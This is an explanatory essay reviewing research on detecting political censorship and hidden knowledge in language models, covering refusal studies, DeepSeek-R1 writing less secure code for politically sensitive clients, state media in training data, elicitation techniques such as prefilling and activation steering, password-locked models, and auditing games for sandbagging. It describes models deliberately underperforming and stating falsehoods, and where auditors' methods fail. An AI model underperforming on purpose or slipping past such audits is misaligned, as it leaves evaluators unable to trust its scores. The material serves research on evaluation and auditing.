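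Decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese internet, so missing training data might explain the result. In that case, asking in English should help a lot, because the model could draw on English sources. Refusals did fall in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also considered whether weaker technology or different customers might be responsible. They compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions about China, and the difference between Chinese and American models shrank considerably.

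The second test may not distinguish a data gap from a political rule because of how those 30 questions were chosen. Pan and Xu picked the topics by their own judgement and then confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on them. Topics that appear on Baidu are probably also well covered in Chinese training data, so we would expect fewer refusals on them under either explanation. The language test is better evidence against a data gap, though a model trained mainly on Chinese text might lack the same facts when asked in English.

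The timing of the models' release is another clue. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released later. But ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu conclude that data, markets and technology may contribute to the gap but cannot fully account for it. They add that their study does not prove that regulation caused it. State media in the training data may also influence the answers.

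Wrong answers are even harder to interpret than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, and found them in about 22% of DeepSeek's responses and 6% to 10% of those from the American models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) instead excluded false descriptions from their count of refusals because a company is unlikely to steer its model towards making things up. The same answer about Liu would therefore count as censorship in one study and as unusable data in the other.

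Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were false. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the US and other developed countries.

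The researchers also sorted refusals by form. An error message, or the same wording in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter or a prewritten message, while varied wording suggests that the model generated the refusal.

Some refusals cited a lack of information about the person. Asked about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, Mistral's model replied that it relied on training data up to 2023. Noels and colleagues note that a model could have invented an answer in such cases, so citing a lack of information might itself reflect extra caution about certain people. That is possible, but the misspelling is a simpler explanation. An auditor can check whether a model lacks information by asking where the person was born or what their job was. A model that answers these questions but declines to discuss the person's arrest has at least some information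 about them.

### Changing the request instead of the subject

Another approach is to keep the subject and remove whatever might make the request objectionable. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. The team built 3,600 political prompts from censored tweets and from questions thought to trigger censorship in China. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics, and the team inserted them into a neutral template that asked whether the model could answer questions about them. Safety concerns might explain a refusal of an inflammatory request, but hardly of a neutral question about the same topic, so the team counted the refusals that remained as censorship.

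Refusal rates fell sharply in most of the seven models. GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 32.5% to 0.9%. The rate for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell less, from 25.8% to 11.8%.

However, the new prompt is a different task. A model can say it is able to answer questions about a protest and then refuse the first one, and models predict their own refusals imperfectly. The paper also interprets its numbers inconsistently. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship, while its formal definition counts the remaining refusals as censorship. Llama 3.3 70B is among the most censored models according to the introduction's interpretation, but the least censored according to the formal definition.

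Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate of 26.7% on the neutral prompts is close to meaningless, because the calculation leaves out the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up only about 3% of all its replies, so the model's main problem with the template was probably inability.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's output in unexpected ways. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical constituent at a time from coding prompts. Both which constituent was removed and where it had been in the prompt significantly affected how likely open models were to write insecure code. A test that adds a political phrase to a prompt therefore also needs a comparison prompt with a neutral phrase of the same form.

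### Insecure code for Tibet

This problem affects the best-known test of whether politics can lower the quality of an answer. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. They added irrelevant details to the system prompt, such as the client's industry or location, and ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations. They used the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app did not affect the answers.

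Without added details, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, before it refused, which is good evidence that it was able to write the code. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the model's own training.

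The less secure code is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of the difference. Each configuration produced 250 answers. If the baseline also used 250 and all the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.2-point increase is about 1 to 16 points. CrowdStrike chose to highlight the Tibet figure from among 121 configurations, and effects picked for their size tend to be overestimates. Still, chance alone would not be expected to concentrate the effect on terms that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

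If the effect is real, it has at least four possible causes:

| Explanation | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | It would produce worse code for disfavoured groups, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code |
| Side effect of political training | The model may have learned negative associations with names such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work; CrowdStrike finds this plausible but did not test it |
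| Poorer training data | Code connected with some regions may be worse, but Falun Gong is not a region |
| Sensitivity to wording | Any added phrase might change the code, but this doesn't explain why political phrases stand out |

TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* raises training data as a possible explanation and notes that code for the United States was the most secure. Comparing the United States with Tibet is useful because "based in the USA" and "based in Tibet" have the same form. CrowdStrike tested both phrases, but its headline figure compares Tibet with prompts that had no added phrase.

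Earlier figures from the company, reported in September 2025, suggest that the cause may not be specific to China. According to The Decoder, the share of insecure or faulty code rose from 23% for standard requests to over 42% for projects involving the Islamic State. Governments around the world condemn that group, so the model may write worse code for anyone its training data describes very negatively. Tom's Hardware quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying that people had worried about deliberately degraded code "largely without evidence".

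CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify the reason. FDD (2025), a less cautious brief from a Washington think tank, linked the findings to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". The test showed an average increase in insecure code, but not that anyone intended or exploited it. More prompts of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question, because sabotage and an accidental side effect would both produce worse code for the same groups.

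### Repeated samples and automatic graders

Random variation affects all of these studies. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Japan's then prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, in three of five attempts, so a user who tried once might have concluded either that the model criticises Japanese leaders or that it doesn't. Even with five attempts, a model that refuses half the time has about a 3% chance of refusing all five. When a study covers hundreds of combinations, such runs are easy to mistake for a fixed rule.

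Repeating the same questions does not make up for having few of them. Pan and Xu collected about 14,500 answers per model in each language, but to only 145 questions. The Oversight Board's thousands of responses cover only ten places. Its statistical analysis accounts for this and estimates that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.1. The odds were clearly higher for restrictive places, but how much higher is very uncertain.

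Most of these studies also use other AI models to grade the answers, because 150,000 replies are too many to read by hand. A grader that makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups usually makes a real gap look smaller. Mistakes that depend on the subject are more dangerous because they can create a gap where none exists. For example, when asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two famous people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The grader that Noels and colleagues used marked this as a refusal. Such mistakes would make people with common names seem more censored than others.

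Checks of graders against human judgement vary in quality. The Board's graders agreed with human reviewers on 97% of 390 responses reserved for this check. CrowdStrike's grader was 91% accurate on 85 pieces of code, so its error rate was slightly larger than the increase CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. That doesn't invalidate the result, but it matters if political words in the code influenced the grader. Yadav and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with the majority verdict of three AI graders, one of which was GPT-4o itself.

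The choice of grader can affect results more than random variation between runs. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that interpret images on photographs related to Chinese politics. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds typically changed the results by less than 3 points. Two AI graders scored all 21,708 responses. By both graders' scores, Chinese models more often described the images in line with the government's narrative, by an estimated factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the grader.

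The results also depend on what the grader counts as a refusal. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, switching from English to Chinese reduced the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided the task without openly declining. They sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. Counting these evasions as failures to help widened the gap again, though it remained smaller than in English.

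Yang and colleagues found a similar shift across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models. Open refusals became rarer, while descriptions that followed the official line became more common. A model that calls the famous photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade" has not refused, so counting only refusals would have made the newer models look less restricted.

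## Tracing an answer to the training data

Matched prompts often can't show whether the developer has a rule about the subject or the training data covers it badly. Bad coverage can slant an answer without any decision by the developer. If most of the text about a government in some language praises it, the model will tend to praise it too unless later training changes that.

Gaps in a collection of pictures have a similar effect. Advertisers usually set watches to about ten past ten, so photographs of clock faces showing other times are relatively rare. Image generators became known for drawing that time even when the user asked for another, although nobody at the companies wanted this. To test this explanation, a developer could add many captioned pictures of other times and train the model again. If the model still drew the hands in the wrong places, it probably couldn't turn a stated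 time into positions on a dial.

An investigator who suspects that an answer comes from the training data needs to know whether the relevant material is in that data, whether the model learned from it, and whether adding it to training changes the answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses all three questions in six linked studies, the first five about China.

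| Study | What the team did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for text coordinated by the Chinese state | Direct, for that corpus |
| 2 | Tested whether commercial models could complete such text from memory | Indirect evidence that the models saw it in training |
| 3 | Trained an open-weight model further on such text | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, correlational for the effect of state media |
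| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | Causal for the effect of language, correlational for the effect of state media |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with press freedom there | Correlational |

### State-coordinated text in the corpus

The team started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government-written scripts, and 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Chinese app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web pages, for documents that shared enough five-word sequences with these articles to suggest copying.

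About 3.1 million of the nearly 190 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. A developer who excluded those sites would therefore have kept most of the copied text.

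*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's Good Authority article for general readers, reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in the corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. The two counts aren't comparable, because the first includes text copied anywhere on the web, while the second includes only pages hosted by Wikipedia. When the team also searched for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was 12.

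Commercial developers might have removed such text before training, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it closely reproduced the other ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen, but the team estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones.

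These completions are good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data. They don't show how much such text the data contained, or whether it affected the models' answers to other questions.

### Adding the text and measuring the change

Only the third study changed the training data. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 extra documents of one kind: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English.

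The team asked each copy 144 political questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the original model, which had not been trained on the extra documents, so 50% would mean no change. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of answers were judged more favourable. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is "a democratic country".

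The comparison between the three corpora matters more than the 80% because it suggests that the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general, or even of other state-controlled news on the same events. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to commercial models. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the scripted articles came after everything except the English post-training. In a commercial model's pretraining, they would be mixed with far more text of other kinds.

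The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less strongly to English. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

To check this, the team asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after they were translated into a single language, without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 53%, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

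With AI models as judges, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The effect was stronger in the larger model from each company. The pattern also held for 822 questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Besides state media, another possible reason is that Chinese speakers write more warmly about their own country without any prompting from the state, and a model would learn from that too. This explanation is somewhat less likely because several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. Patriotism wouldn't explain that, but friendly coverage in Chinese state media might. A third possibility is that developers' tuning works differently in different languages.

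In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) made a closer comparison by asking for information in the same Chinese words and changing only the script. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the internet is less censored, mainly use traditional ones. When the team asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, it mentioned "tense relations" with the Han majority, but in traditional characters it described camps and genocide.

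They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on subjects that Chinese censors target, including 500 political prisoners, and on 491 random nouns as a control. They report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but the detailed results are mixed:

- **Opinion.** Four models gave significantly less opinionated answers in simplified characters. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did so for the random nouns, which suggests a general difference between the scripts.
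- **Resemblance to censored text.** The team trained a classifier to tell Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. It labelled significantly more simplified answers as censored for four models, one of which (Llama 3.2) showed the same difference on the nouns. For the two Claude models, it labelled many traditional answers as censored and almost no simplified ones.
- **Refusals.** The models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times against 7,850), the opposite of what censored training data would lead one to expect. The study counts a significant gap in either direction as possible evidence of bias.

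The classifier results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models are the most persuasive, because these models showed no such difference on the nouns. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that even these results could be due to cultural differences or the amount of training text in each script.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway. A government that controls the media in such a country controls much of what people write in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

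The local-language answers favoured those in power more as press freedom decreased. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models gave about equally favourable answers in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the local language. Part of the pattern may therefore come from critical journalism in free countries. Good Authority reports that the pattern persisted when the team repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

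Countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways, including wealth and how much their people publish online. A model might also give blander answers in a language it knows poorly. To check this, the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. That makes a general effect of language less likely, but the team had only 37 countries and no control over their media, so it couldn't isolate the effect of state control.

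Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that they make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. The 1.64% for Chinese isn't directly comparable because it covers only text that matched the two narrower collections of articles.

### Whether anyone intended it

The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try in future, if they are not already doing so. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) presents the findings alongside a stronger 2025 claim by McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi wrote that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to infect AI models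 with false claims.

The two statements are compatible, because Sadeghi was writing about propaganda for foreign audiences and the six studies mostly concern what governments tell their own citizens. Intent affects how to classify a slanted answer, even though the answer could be identical either way. If a government scripts an article for newspaper readers and a web crawler happens to collect it, the chatbot's slant comes from one-sided data. If the government publishes the article to change what chatbots write, the slant is policy-driven, although the developer had no part in it.

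The blog flyingpenguin (2026) also objects to English as the standard of comparison, arguing that the paper's criteria for state influence would apply equally to American national narratives in English. The country comparison gave similar results with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, so the pattern doesn't depend on English. However, none of the three languages is neutral, and the studies measure only differences between languages.

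One-sided web text also can't easily explain how Chinese models behave. When Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts. This fits Pan and Xu's finding that refusals depend more on where a model comes from than on the language of the question. Chinese developers may also use different training data on purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite press reports that Chinese AI companies remove politically problematic material before training, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for local models. A fact that an American model lacks by accident could therefore be missing from a Chinese model because of a policy.

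### Undisclosed training data

Almost all of this evidence about commercial models relies on an analogy with open corpora. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed only that they used publicly available data for the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. The team searched Common Crawl, the web archive from which CulturaX also derives, for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules, and found material from 325. Commercial models probably learned from many of the same pages. But their developers also filter the web, give some sources more weight, and add licensed or synthetic text, so a document's share of an open corpus may differ greatly from its share of a company's training data.

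Memorisation tests only partly solve this problem. If a model completes a distinctive phrase, the phrase was probably in its training data, but failure to complete it doesn't rule that out, because models memorise only a small part of the data they are trained on.

The student with the poliovirus question faces the same difficulty. Someone could count the pages in an open corpus that name CD155 as the virus's receptor. If there were thousands, a wrong answer would be unlikely to come from an accidental gap in the model's training data. But the developer might have filtered virology out of that data, and the open corpus wouldn't show it.

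### Models that never learned the subject

Researchers who train their own models know what they left out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical material from a corpus of educational web pages, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their most effective method replaced individual medical words with a placeholder and kept the rest of the page. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

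The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as an unfiltered model in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their answers to health questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", or fluent but false. Such answers look quite different from refusals, but a model that can't answer a question may also refuse it. When the researchers trained the models to decline health questions, the model whose training data had medical words removed declined about twice as often as the unfiltered one. A user who received such a refusal might wrongly assume that the model was withholding an answer.

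Retraining can reveal whether a model lacks an ability or has only been trained not to show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that safety training after pretraining often works as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Rathi and Radford compared filtering the training data with unlearning, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The unlearned model was at first worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it needed 13 times less retraining to catch up with an untreated model than did the model trained on data with medical words removed. A model's performance before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how much it knows.

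O'Brien and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without texts on biological threats with models treated by circuit breaking, which also scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. When they then trained both kinds on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge, but the filtered ones did not. Since the articles taught nothing about biological threats, the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of training on the subject itself, over ten times more than earlier safeguards of this kind.

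Neither experiment retrained a model that had only learned to refuse. Unlearning and circuit breaking are meant to be stronger than refusal training, and earlier work cited in both papers found that further training easily undoes ordinary refusals. The contrast between a model that only refuses and one that is ignorant would therefore probably be at least as great as in these experiments.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the material was missing, though. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data and, in some models, also suppressed the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much retraining on medical papers each billion-parameter model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

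| Treatment | Tokens of retraining needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

The model that developers trained against medicine took about 20 times as long to recover as the one trained without the medical documents. The filtered model's quick recovery does not necessarily conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because it was measured by how well the model predicted medical papers, which probably improves as soon as a model picks up their style, while they used factual questions, which require the facts. An outsider who retrains a model of unknown history would therefore need to test for the facts. Even then, a slow recovery could mean either that the developer left the subject out of the training data or that it trained the model against the subject from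 the start.

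## Trying to bring out the missing answer

Researchers can try to get a missing answer out of a model by retraining it, or by simpler methods such as rewording the question, asking it many times, or showing the model good answers to other questions. All of these are called elicitation, and a success is much more informative than a failure. If the student's chatbot names CD155 in reply to a prompt that doesn't mention it, the model almost certainly has the fact, because a lucky guess at that name is very unlikely. Even after a hundred failures, another wording might still work.

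A success counts only if the prompt didn't supply the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translation, where it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. Similarly, the student learns little if the model answers yes to "Is it CD155?", since models often agree with what a user suggests.

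Conclusions based on failed attempts can go out of date. In a 2025 benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found a form of steering that matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven models, so the earlier failure was due to the method used. A test score obtained by prompting is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, although regulators may read a low score as a sign of safety.

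### Censored models that sometimes answer correctly

Most elicitation research uses models that researchers have trained to hide something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese open-weight models as their developers released them. When asked about the treatment of the Uyghurs, for example, a Qwen3 model usually wrote falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, which already suggested that it had the facts.

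The team tested 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. To find out what a full answer would contain, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single facts. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a different model. This left more than 1,500 facts. One was that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

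Each Qwen3 model then answered every question ten times under each technique, and an AI judge compared the answers with the list. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

| Class of technique | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 68.8% |
| Instructing the model to be honest | 26.9% | 76.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 36.7% | 77.4% |
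| Having the model write the user's next message | 18.4% | 53.6% |
| Having the model continue a plain text instead of a chat | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| Showing it truthful answers to unrelated questions | 49.7% | 85.9% |
| Steering its internal activations | 39.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuning it on unrelated examples of honesty | 73.2% | 77.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the facts, scored 97.8% on the same measure. Removing the models' internal refusal direction also helped.

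Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from about 26% to 73%, but helped the larger model less than several simpler techniques did. Having the models write the user's next message lowered both models' scores, although this technique had worked well in earlier studies of other models. An auditor who had tried only that technique might have concluded that the smaller model knew hardly any of the facts.

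No technique removed all the falsehoods. Even after fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's individual answers contradicted at least one fact on the list, down from 45%.

Two of the techniques need no access to a model's parameters, so the team also tried them on much larger models. Truthful answers to unrelated questions raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 26.1% to 92.0%. Having the model continue a plain text raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 41.3% to 91.7% and Qwen3.5-397B's from 39.5% to 80.5%.

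### Could the training have taught the facts?

The smaller Qwen3 model is very unlikely to have learned the facts during fine-tuning. The training examples were conversations on unrelated subjects, in which a user asks whether the previous answer was honest and the model replies truthfully. They contained nothing from which a model could learn when Li Hongzhi left China. The larger Qwen3 model wrote the replies, so the facts can't have come from a Western model either.

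Some of the listed facts are easier to guess than a date. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station increased public suspicion. A model that had only become more willing to criticise the authorities might write something similar without knowing about the incident. Part of the rise to 73% could therefore reflect a change of tone, and the study doesn't separate facts that are easy to guess from those that aren't.

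It is also unclear how much the honesty in the examples mattered. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data raised truthfulness too, as did filling the conversation with random earlier exchanges. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some techniques work by disrupting the censorship training. When they replaced the answers in the chat data with ones written by DeepSeek, the benefit disappeared, so the original answers may also have moved the model towards non-Chinese views. Under either explanation, the model must already have had the names and dates.

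The choice of questions affects how large the improvements look. The team started with 960 questions and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. A grader gave 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages and used ten of them to tune the techniques. A question with four false answers and one correct one averaged 20, so it was more likely to be kept than a question the model always refused, which averaged 50.

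This selection helps explain why Qwen3-32B recovered 68.8% of the facts without any special technique. Its answers to many questions were mixed, so a pool of ten answers often included correct ones. If the team had picked questions that the model always refused, the starting score would have been far lower, and any technique that stops refusals would have looked much more effective. The 68.8% therefore doesn't measure how heavily Alibaba, Qwen's developer, censors its models in general.

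The recovered facts rule out a data gap as the main explanation for these answers. The team ran the Qwen3 models itself, which also rules out a filter in Alibaba's own app. That leaves the models' training, but the experiment can't show whether Alibaba intended each falsehood or some were side effects of training the models to avoid the subject.

### Models that recognise their own false answers

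Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect their own false answers. They showed each model its earlier answers as if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 86%, close to the 92% that GPT-4.1 mini reached on the same answers. The smaller model's accuracy was 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini.

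Asking the smaller model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies gave very different results. It reported inaccuracies in 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones, which is worse than chance. The same model can therefore be fairly good at judging a text but useless at assessing its own answers when asked directly. All of these figures probably make performance look somewhat better than it is, because the team left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful.

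The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained them on pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored answers, the probes were 71% accurate for Qwen3-32B and 83% accurate for the smaller model. For the larger model, they also flagged 43% of the truthful answers.

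Casademunt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent internally whether their censored statements are true. The probes' results on other data make that less certain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones (0.61 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). They did much better at detecting deception in role-play (0.79 and 0.82), so they may be detecting something related to deceiving a user more than falsehood itself. The recovered facts are much stronger evidence than the probe results that the models had the knowledge.

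### Models built to hide a skill

Nobody outside the company knows which skills a commercial model has but doesn't show, so it is hard to check whether an elicitation method found them all. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's performance with the password shows that it has the skill, and the researchers then try to bring the skill out without the password.

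In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Fine-tuning it on a handful of good solutions recovered most of its hidden ability, and for tasks with long answers a single solution was often enough. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also restored ability on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

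The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on solutions that were often wrong recovered less of the skill, no matter how many examples the researchers used. They warn that the method may become unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples.

These experiments start with a model that is known to be hiding something, but an auditor usually has to find that out without accusing models that are simply weak. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how many of the five were underperforming deliberately.

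The blue team first spent up to 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and suspected all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

| Method | Hidden skills | False alarms |
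|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Missed one sandbagging model and raised moderate suspicion of the other | Many |
| Trying prompts that might raise scores | Raised one sandbagging model's score by 8 points | Many, because honest models' scores also rose |
| Probes for deception | Correctly pointed to one sandbagging model | Some, triggered by harmless habits such as double negatives |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test | Brought out both models' hidden skills | Some, with rises of about 10 points in honest models |
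| Fine-tuning on an example from a different test | Worked on the model that underperformed widely, but not on the one that did so on a single test | Some |
| Training the model not to refuse | Brought out nothing | None |

Several false alarms came from mistaking inability for suppression. One honest model was a copy of a small Llama model that the red team had made look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. The team rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging, though the rules of the game encouraged confident verdicts. An AI tool for reading transcripts flagged another honest model partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half, which the tool treated as a sign of trying to look average.

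Prompting was misleading because scores change for many reasons. The blue team tried prompts that shouldn't help an honest model, including Bible verses, and some honest models improved anyway. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparing a model with one known to be honest didn't help much.

The blue team also made the opposite mistake. It correctly suspected a model of underperforming on a hacking test, then fine-tuned the model on examples from two other tests. The hacking score didn't improve, so the team changed its verdict to honest. It had run out of time to fine-tune the model on an example from the hacking test. When the researchers did this after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 points.

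Single-example fine-tuning was the best method in the study, but Taylor and colleagues recommend it mainly for removing underperformance, not for detecting it. A 10-point rise shows that a model could have done better, but not whether anyone had made it underperform. The evidence is also limited to one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. The red team had trained the underperformance in directly, and full performance may be harder to elicit from models that underperform for other reasons.

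### Scoring worse than a guess

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss. They can use a forced-choice test, in which the examinee has to pick one of the given answers to every question. Someone who really can't remember has to guess and will score close to chance, so an examinee who scores far below chance has probably recognised correct answers and avoided them.

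Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 four-option questions right. A guesser would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. The probability of getting 12 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001, with k running from 0 to 12.

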